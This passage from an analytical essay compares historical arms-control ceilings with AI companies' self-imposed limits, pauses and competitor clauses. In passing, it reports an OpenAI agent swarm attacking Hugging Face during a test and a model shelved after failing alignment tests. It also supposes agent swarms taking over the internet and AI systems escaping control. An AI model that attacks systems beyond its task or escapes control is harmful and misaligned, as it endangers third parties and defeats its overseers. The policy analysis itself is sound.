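Sabotage therefore looks more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of their system include verification, which would also help governments tell a real breach from a false alarm. Without it, a government that misreads its intelligence could attack a rival that had stayed within the limit.

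States can also prepare to withstand a rival's lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of entering an all-out race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In Jervis's terms, such measures reduce what a party loses if it cooperates and the other side cheats, so it can wait for clear evidence before responding. They also lengthen the rival's breakout time without requiring its consent. How much time they add depends on how powerful the rival's system is, which nobody can measure before the system exists.

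## What happened to ceilings in arms control

States have agreed several times to limit how many weapons they hold, or how powerful each one may be, without banning them. These limits resemble an AI ceiling more closely than bans do, because every party keeps the permitted weapons and the people and factories that could produce stronger ones. Of the five limits below, the shortest held for about three and a half years, and the longest is formally still in force.

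### The naval treaties

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger battle fleets. According to an account from Kansas State University, the US Navy's General Board proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. The governments settled on about half of that. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, gives the text of the treaty they signed in Washington with France and Italy. The treaty capped capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches in calibre, and with a few listed exceptions, none of the five could start building one for ten years.

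The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each government promised to tell the others when it started a replacement ship and to report the ship's standard displacement, which is its weight ready for sea but without fuel, along with its length, beam (width) and average draught (depth below the waterline). Those figures allow a rough check, because a floating ship displaces its own weight in water:

displacement in tons ≈ *k* × length × beam × draught / 35

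The dimensions are in feet, 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh about a ton, and *k* is the share of the surrounding box that the hull fills. A ship 720 feet long and 105 wide, with a draught of 29 feet and *k* = 0.56, displaces about 35,000 tons. If its true draught is 32 feet, it displaces nearly 39,000. A foreign attaché could estimate the length from a photograph but could not see the extra three feet of draught, which would be under water.

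Competition moved almost at once to cruisers, the next class down. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers. Most existing cruisers were much smaller. But a navy that built an 8,000-ton ship risked meeting a 10,000-ton one, so all five powers were soon building to the limit.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the three largest navies' total cruiser tonnage, with separate totals for ships with guns larger than 6.1 inches and ships with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan responded with the Mogami class, officially 8,500 tons, which carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns. The United States and Britain then built large light cruisers of their own. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the Mogamis' guns with 8-inch ones, turning ships that had complied when built into heavy cruisers. The 1930 treaty also closed a gap in the definition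 of an aircraft carrier, which had covered only ships above 10,000 tons. By then Japan was already building a carrier of about 8,000 tons.

Some navies exceeded the limits and reported figures that complied. Italy's Zara-class cruisers displaced more than 11,000 tons, and its Littorio-class battleships, officially 35,000 tons, displaced more than 40,000. Germany, which had a separate agreement with Britain, did much the same with the Bismarck. Japanese designers sometimes exceeded the limits by accident because they miscalculated how heavy their ships would be. A limit that nobody can measure well most disadvantages the party that takes it most seriously. The American cruiser Pensacola came out about 900 tons under the limit because its designers had been so careful to save weight.

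The Washington treaty ended because Japan no longer accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American and British ones. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, the earliest date its text allowed. Documents listed by the US State Department's Office of the Historian show that Japan also left the next naval conference, refused a limit on battleship guns and rejected an exchange of building plans. But no party had withdrawn during the treaty's fixed term. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the treaty a relative success, which is one reason Finke would leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement, unless some state outside it had a realistic chance of catching up.

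### The escalator clause

Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in March 1936. It limited the size of individual ships but no longer the total tonnage of each navy, as NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), the chief American delegate called the lack of a total tonnage limit and the absence of Japan and Italy "regrettable but unavoidable omissions".

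The signatories knew that Japan might build whatever it liked, so they made their new limit on battleship guns conditional. They lowered it to 14 inches, but it would return to 16 if any of the Washington powers failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its next five battleships and kept them. The United States had waited, and it switched to 16-inch guns.

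The other provision was Article 25, the escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, any party could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, and consult them on keeping the departure small. After three months it could go ahead. The 1930 treaty had a similar clause. *Retention of naval tonnage*, from the Office of the Historian, lists 1936 correspondence about ships that the three largest navies kept under that clause and a related article.

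The parties soon used the new clause. Time reported that in February 1938 they heard Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and asked Tokyo whether this was true. In their note, quoted in a chronology on ibiblio, they warned that without explicit assurances they would have to treat the reports as authentic. Japan declined to give details and, according to Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED*, replied that it was illogical to assume a breach merely because it would not supply information.

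A 1938 diplomatic telegram published by the Office of the Historian admits that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limits, which was what Article 25 of the 1936 treaty required, but argues that Japan's refusal to share information affected American security in itself. The parties in effect treated secrecy as a breach. On 30 June 1938 they raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a similar protocol that day, and UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records that Italy joined in December.

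The rumours had understated the breach by a third. Japan's new battleship, the Yamato, displaced more than 60,000 tons and had 18.1-inch guns. Even so, the parties detected the breach and responded long before the ship was finished. Japan laid the keel in November 1937, the parties raised their limit about eight months later, and the ship took another three and a half years to complete. If a rival could train a forbidden model in four months, a response that took eight would come after the model was finished.

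An escalator clause makes it easier to join a limit, since a party knows it can exceed the limit if an outsider does. It also reduces what an outsider can gain by exceeding the limit. But it lets the least restrained power set the level for everyone, and a false alarm can trigger it. Some AI companies have included comparable clauses about competitors in their own policies.

### SALT I: counting launchers

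In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement, the part of SALT I that limited offensive weapons. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Americans had 1,054 on land and the Soviets about 1,600, including those under construction. The agreement limited launchers on submarines to 710 for the Americans and 950 for the Soviets, though each side had to retire older launchers to reach its limit.

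Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The agreement capped launchers because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't see how many warheads are on the missile inside.

The United States had begun deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, two years before it signed. By the late 1970s, 550 of its land-based missiles carried three warheads each, and 496 submarine missiles carried about ten. Counting one target for each of the others, the number of separate targets that American missiles could hit was

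550 × 3 + 496 × 10 + 664 = 7,274

A decade earlier, the same 1,710 launchers could have hit 1,710 targets. The cap on launchers had held exactly, but the number of targets they could hit, which the cap was supposed to limit, had grown more than fourfold.

At first this shift in competition suited the Americans, who were ahead in the technology. But their lead shrank when the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. Its larger missiles could carry more warheads or heavier ones, and by the end of the decade American officials worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy most American silos.

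The agreement expired in October 1977, but both governments kept observing it. The US Senate never approved its successor, SALT II, but both governments largely observed that too until the United States announced in 1986 that it would no longer be bound. Later treaties also limited warheads. The last, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for on-site inspections.

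New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* notes that it kept to the limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that in September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides observe the limits for another year, and that the United States did not respond. Just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington was declining to talk under current conditions.

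The United States objected to the treaty partly because it covered only two countries. RFE/RL quotes a US official as telling a conference in Geneva that a treaty with one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when the United States faced several. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it gave no timetable.

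The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls this the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons. Strictly speaking, there were earlier gaps, including the years after October 1977, but they made little difference because both sides still preferred the old limits to a race and kept to them.

### The test ban: a limit that was hard to measure

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It capped the strength of tests rather than their number. Of the five limits, it most resembles a ceiling on measured capability, because each side had to infer the other's yields from earthquake sensors thousands of kilometres away.

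Seismologists assign an explosion a magnitude *m*, which rises with the logarithm of its yield *Y* in kilotons. The relation depends on the rock. Commonly used formulas for the two main test sites are approximately

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A test of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, would have a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk, because the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the signal. Applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test of that size would give a yield of about 460 kilotons. American analysts made some correction for this but disagreed about how large it should be. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, concluded in 1988 that the measurements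 were consistent with compliance.

The two governments settled the matter by measuring each other's tests on site. In August and September 1988, each let the other's scientists into its test area to lower a cable into the ground near a bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the scientists calculated the yield from how fast it did so. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to take such measurements at any test the other planned above 50 kilotons. It came into force that December, two months after the Soviet Union's last test.

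So a dispute over measurement lasted for most of the period in which the limit mattered, even though the instruments worked and the quantity had an agreed unit. The dispute ended because each side gained access that let it calibrate its measurements. AI capability has no agreed unit, and governments might need similar access before they trust each other's tests of AI models.

The limit did little to shift competition because it barely obstructed it. It took effect only in March 1976, and the United States used the time before then to carry out several tests above it. Missiles with many warheads needed smaller warheads anyway. Designers could also test a large bomb at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield, and in 1983 the United States introduced a bomb of more than a megaton. The treaty is still in force, but both countries stopped testing in the early 1990s.

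### The Iran deal: a limit designed around breakout time

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years. The figure is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors use uranium at about this level, and weapons usually use about 90 per cent.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent is done by the time it reaches 3.67 per cent. In natural uranium, about 1 atom in 140 is uranium-235. At 3.67 per cent it is 1 in 27, so the centrifuges have removed 113 of the 139 unwanted atoms. By the standard formula for enrichment work, with 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste, reaching 3.67 per cent takes 73 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Reaching 20 per cent takes 95 per cent of that work, and reaching 60 per cent takes 99 per cent.

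A cap on the level alone would therefore have left Iran close to a weapon, so the negotiators also capped the stockpile at about 203 kilograms of enriched uranium and the working centrifuges at 5,060. They wanted a breakout time of at least a year, counting only the time to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A rough calculation shows how the parts fit together. Making 25 kilograms at 90 per cent takes about 4,800 units of work from natural uranium, and the permitted stockpile would save about 900 of them. If each centrifuge does 0.9 units a year, the time needed is

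(4,800 − 900) / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 0.86 years

or a little over ten months, plus the time to rearrange the machines.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the sites with inspectors, cameras, seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and it repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the main limits. The deal did not cap missiles, which Iran went on developing, and it allowed some research on faster centrifuges.

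Better monitoring could not have saved the deal. In May 2018 the United States withdrew and restored its sanctions, which removed most of what Iran gained by complying, its payoff from mutual restraint in the repeated game. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then openly exceeded them in steps, enriching uranium to 4.5 per cent in July 2019, 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. It also installed the faster centrifuges. When Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Even the 5,060 centrifuges allowed under the original deal could have finished enriching enough for the first weapon in about five days.

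### South Korea's missiles

A strong ally set the remaining limit for a dependent one. In 1979 South Korea agreed to limit its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms in return for American help with missile technology. The United States could enforce this fairly easily because South Korea relied on it for components and defence.

North Korea was under no such limit. As its missiles improved, South Korea asked for longer ranges, and the United States agreed to 300 kilometres in 2001 and 800 in 2012. It dropped the payload limit in 2017 and ended the restrictions in May 2021. The 2001 rules also allowed cruise missiles of any range if the payload was small enough, and South Korean engineers developed some that eventually reached about 1,500 kilometres. After 2017 they built ballistic missiles with much heavier warheads. A missile that carries two tonnes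 for 800 kilometres can carry less weight further, so the range limit had become less effective before it ended.

The rules lasted 42 years, and no one seriously accused South Korea of breaking them. But the limit rose whenever an outsider's behaviour made it look too low, much as it would have under an escalator clause.

| Limit | What it capped | How the parties checked | Where competition moved | How it ended |
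|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–1938 | Total tonnage, ship size, gun calibre | Each navy's own reports | Cruisers, then large light cruisers; carriers | Japan left at the end of the term; the others raised the size limit |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Warheads per missile, larger missiles | Expired in 1977; observed informally, then replaced |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Yield of underground tests | Seismic signals; on-site measurement from 1990 | Little; designers tested at reduced yield | Still in force, but both sides stopped testing |
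| Iran deal, 2015 | Enrichment level, stockpile, centrifuges | IAEA inspectors and instruments | Missiles, centrifuge research | US withdrawal in 2018; Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
| South Korean missiles, 1979–2021 | Range and payload | Reliance on US technology | Cruise missiles, heavier warheads | Raised in steps, then ended by agreement |

### Did the limits save anything?

U.S. Naval Institute's *naval arms control wins* (1991) treats the naval treaties as an example of how arms control can benefit both sides, because each could give up ships it needed only against the other. The treaties probably prevented a lot of construction. If the three main navies had grown to the sizes the General Board proposed, they would have had 1,235,000 more tons of capital ships than the treaty allowed. The 1930 limits on heavy cruisers and the 1922 limits on carriers total about 786,000 tons,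 so even if all those ships were substitutes for battleships, the navies built less than they might have. The 1930 treaty also extended the pause in replacing capital ships to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

But the General Board's figures reflected what admirals wanted, which legislatures might never have funded, so the calculation may exaggerate the savings.

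The defence analyst Matthew Costlow concludes from the same history that agreements typically shift competition to areas they don't control rather than end it. He adds that they can discourage decisions needed for deterrence. The Washington treaty, for example, barred the United States from strengthening its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain from strengthening Hong Kong. Japan captured Guam and Hong Kong in December 1941, the first month of the Pacific war, and the last major American stronghold in the Philippines fell the following May.

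Both readings can be true of the same treaty, and how much the shift matters depends on whether the new competition is more dangerous than the old. Cruisers were cheaper than battleships and less able to win a war, so moving competition to them was a gain. Carriers are harder to judge. The treaty let each navy convert two unfinished capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped, and the United States and Japan built their first large carriers that way. Carriers decided the war in the Pacific twenty years later, but few people in 1922 could have said that the treaty was directing money towards the stronger weapon. SALT I had a worse result. It capped launchers, and competition moved to putting multiple warheads on each one, which made a first strike more attractive than it would have been with single warheads.

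These cases suggest capping several things together, so that one can't make up for another. The Iran deal did this, and while both sides complied, Iran's breakout time stayed close to what the negotiators intended. The negotiators could set the caps this way because they knew exactly how enrichment level, stockpile size and centrifuges combine to determine breakout time. Nobody has a comparable formula for how training computation, algorithms, data and inference combine to determine AI capability.

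### What AI shares with weapons, and what it lacks

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy "a satisfactory template" for controlling military AI. This is plausible for hardware. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a description of computation as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A cap on large clusters of chips would resemble a cap on tonnage and carry the same risks, since developers could build up to the limit and compete on whatever it doesn't cover. The obvious way to compete outside the cap is through better algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research on them.

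An agreement on AI would also need shorter timescales than the naval treaties. The Yamato took four years to build, and the Washington treaty required two years' notice to leave. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and recommends a notice period of the same length so that the parties can respond to an outsider in time. That would be shorter than the notice in about 70 per cent of 86 agreements that other researchers examined. The rules would also need more frequent revision. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference on technical developments after eight years, while Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise training compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

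The software itself is much less like a weapon. A navy that cheats once gets one extra ship, but a developer that trains one forbidden model can run it on as many chips as it has, and a thief who copies the weights has the whole system. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that proposals for arms control on military AI often target specific, well-defined capabilities because software is so hard to verify. Even these narrow limits are difficult to maintain, because fine-tuning can change a model within hours. Japan needed months in a dockyard to put larger guns on each Mogami-class cruiser, which gave foreign observers some chance of noticing.

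Outsiders also can't confirm that software has been scrapped. The Washington treaty told navies to sink their surplus ships, break them up or strip them for use as targets, and set deadlines for each stage. Before the Iran deal took effect, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, where inspectors could account for it. A developer could hand over a model's weights and still keep a copy.

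## Limits that companies set for themselves

A company that limits only itself doesn't need a rival's agreement or an inspector, and it can change the limit whenever it likes. Since 2023 several AI companies have published rules for when they would hold back, and in 2026 some of them delayed or paused work on models.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own precautions. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a model but couldn't yet take the precautions required for that model's level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that this promise was perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

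The promise was in effect a conditional limit, which Anthropic could exceed once the precautions were ready. To avoid exceeding it by accident, the company designed its tests to give a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods) to reach the level it feared. It tested again after every fourfold increase in effective computation. A model could therefore pass the warning point by at most a factor of four before the next test, which left a margin of about 1.5 times.

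Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing wasn't advanced enough to justify a precise figure. Anthropic (2026) admits in its history of the policy that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. In May 2025, the month it first used level-3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that level-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave technical reasons for each change, and some are persuasive, since a buffer that nobody can measure gives little protection. Other revisions added requirements, such as a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. But the changes to the buffer, the interval and the security standard all made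 the policy easier to comply with.

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic still promised to stop training a model whose capabilities called for better security than the company had in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company no longer commits to following those recommendations if its rivals do not. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It withdrew the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged had not yet arisen.

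Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons in the announcement. It had hoped that other companies and governments would act once a model crossed a threshold, but its models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology they passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. Laboratory trials might have shown whether the risk was high, but stronger models were available before the trials ended. Some of the precautions for later levels also seemed unachievable. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until it had such security could therefore have to pause indefinitely.

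Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as telling Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees explaining more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the change was arguably within the rules. But a self-imposed limit can reassure rivals only if they expect it to last, and they now have less reason to expect that the next one will.

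In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research, in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Neither situation covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a limit would be most useful but would also put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other situations.

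The threshold for automated research has also been hard to define. Anthropic would consider it crossed if AI contributions plausibly doubled the overall rate of progress, so that a year with a ninefold gain in effective computation became a year with an 81-fold gain. In July it clarified that a steady rate wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. A company could therefore hand over much of its research to AI without crossing the threshold, as long as something else was slowing its progress. The threshold would also be crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, but that would be very late to start holding back.

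### Clauses about competitors

The first version of Anthropic's policy gave the company little room to use rivals' behavior as an excuse. Anthropic measured the risk from its models against a world without other advanced AI, and said that a rival having a dangerous model wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

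By May 2025 the exception was much wider. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI had adopted a similar clause the month before in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

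Both clauses resemble the escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty, except that the company has nobody to consult and decides for itself whether a rival has met the condition. OpenAI's clause is stricter because it depends on a rival's release, which is public, while Anthropic could have acted on a belief about what a competitor was going to do. OpenAI's clause also sets a minimum level of safeguards, although the least careful company determines that level.

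Anthropic's claim that one more unsafe model adds little risk is right about some dangers, such as terrorism, because a terrorist who can already use one unguarded model gains little from a second. It is wrong about loss of control, because each additional system could itself escape. If two systems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping, the second raises the chance that at least one escapes from 5 to 9.75 per cent.

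### What companies did in 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not yet ask their employers to slow down. Several explained why in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, thought that pacing would work only internationally and could make things worse if done badly. Signing required little of them, so the letter is weak evidence that anyone would stop. But senior people at six competing companies told each other publicly that they saw the same danger. That is useful information in a stag hunt, where each party will hold back if it expects the others to. John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave this as a reason for signing.

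OpenAI soon did hold back, pausing its frontier training efforts in August and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also describes early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development too.

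The pause is the best evidence so far that a company will restrict development at its own expense. It is less clear whether the written threshold caused the pause, because it also followed an embarrassing accident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was meanwhile revising its safety framework, and that its new monitoring increased its computing needs by about 20 per cent.

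In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by 17 November, seven weeks after that report, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models. The safety standard blocked one version and delayed the series by weeks. If the developers fixed the problem in the next version, the standard worked as intended, but it limited behaviour rather than capability. A capability limit that blocked GPT-6.1 would also have blocked GPT-6.2, unless GPT-6.2 was less capable.

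By then, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had changed his public position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack might have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He expected that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He said Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, but that limiting the pace of development would require other companies' cooperation and, for legal reasons, government support.

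Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, though no incident had forced the delay. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

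Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy probably didn't require either step, since OpenAI was too close for Anthropic to claim a clear lead. The company had weakened its formal commitment in February but restrained itself more in November. The text of a policy is evidently a poor guide to what a company will do, which may be more or less than the policy requires.

The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This comes closer to a capability ceiling than anything else a leading company has proposed. But the limits would evolve, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't specified the first one. As part of the measurement it suggests perplexity, which is calculated as

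perplexity = e^(average of −log *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Companies can measure this precisely, but as MIRI points out about prediction error, it doesn't by itself reveal what a model can do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, reads it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first draft, but until OpenAI names a level, nobody can tell whether a model has exceeded it.

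### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, put Anthropic's measures into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group also modelled the 14-day wait and the longer one, initially 60 to 90 days, that Amodei wants the law to require.

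| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay has a small effect, probably because research continues in the meantime. If methods improve tenfold per year, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 30 per cent more out of the same computation. The company ends up with roughly the model it would have been training at that date anyway. It mainly loses the few weeks of help its researchers would have had from an earlier model.

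A waiting period applies to every generation of models. Each model starts helping to develop the next one later, so the next one also arrives later, and the delays add up. In the table, the delay to the second milestone is nearly twice as long as the waiting period.

These figures depend on some generous assumptions. For the 60-to-90-day rule, the model assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in small steps might rarely have to wait. The 14-day figures are based on a wait that lasts throughout the period in which AI is speeding up AI research, but Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment. All the figures are medians of wide distributions. However, Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining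 delay, and sees some value in a company practising a waiting period before it matters more.

Even with those assumptions, the gains are small next to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The 60-to-90-day wait would add about 2 months before full automation of AI research, and the two steps Anthropic has taken would add a little over 2 weeks. Lifland favors a longer wait and caps on research computation. The group also believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, more than any American company or the United States could provide alone.

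### How long one company can hold out

The time a company can gain by acting alone also depends on how quickly others would catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the lag of open-weight models would roughly double.

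If a company withholds a capability at the level of today's best public models, anyone with enough chips will probably be able to download a similarly capable model, without the company's safeguards, in about three months. The lag varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found that it was about twice as long for hacking. A few months can be useful there because defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equivalent. The benefit against biological weapons is less clear, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine against an unknown agent in three months.

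If the leader stops at a level *L* months ahead of a follower, and the follower continues at a fraction *r* of its earlier pace, the follower catches up after

*L* / *r* months

If the leader pauses, a follower three months behind catches up in three months at full pace, or in six if it had depended on copying the leader and slows to half its pace. Against a follower at full pace, Anthropic's six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead, and a 90-day pause would use up nearly all of it.

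The other closed companies are much closer to Anthropic. Eight days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that model's record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic therefore had almost no lead when it delayed its next model, which makes the delay a more convincing sacrifice than a pause by a company far ahead. The small lead also limits the delay's benefit to the world, because OpenAI can reach the next level during those weeks.

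### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a careful company can change what its rivals do, which he calls a "race to the top". This is Anthropic's answer to the charge that restraint by one company achieves little. Several companies can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal doesn't stop it from being built. How dangerous the AI is depends largely on how its developers train, test and guard it. A company that takes precautions and still succeeds removes its rivals' excuse that they can't take precautions and stay competitive. It can also publish its safety methods for others to use.

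When one company adopts a responsible practice, its rivals have a selfish reason to follow, because researchers with scarce skills prefer to work for responsible companies. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few recruits do so, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks people underestimate this influence because nobody directs it centrally. If he is right, people should judge Anthropic by its effect on the industry's total risk as well as by its own models.

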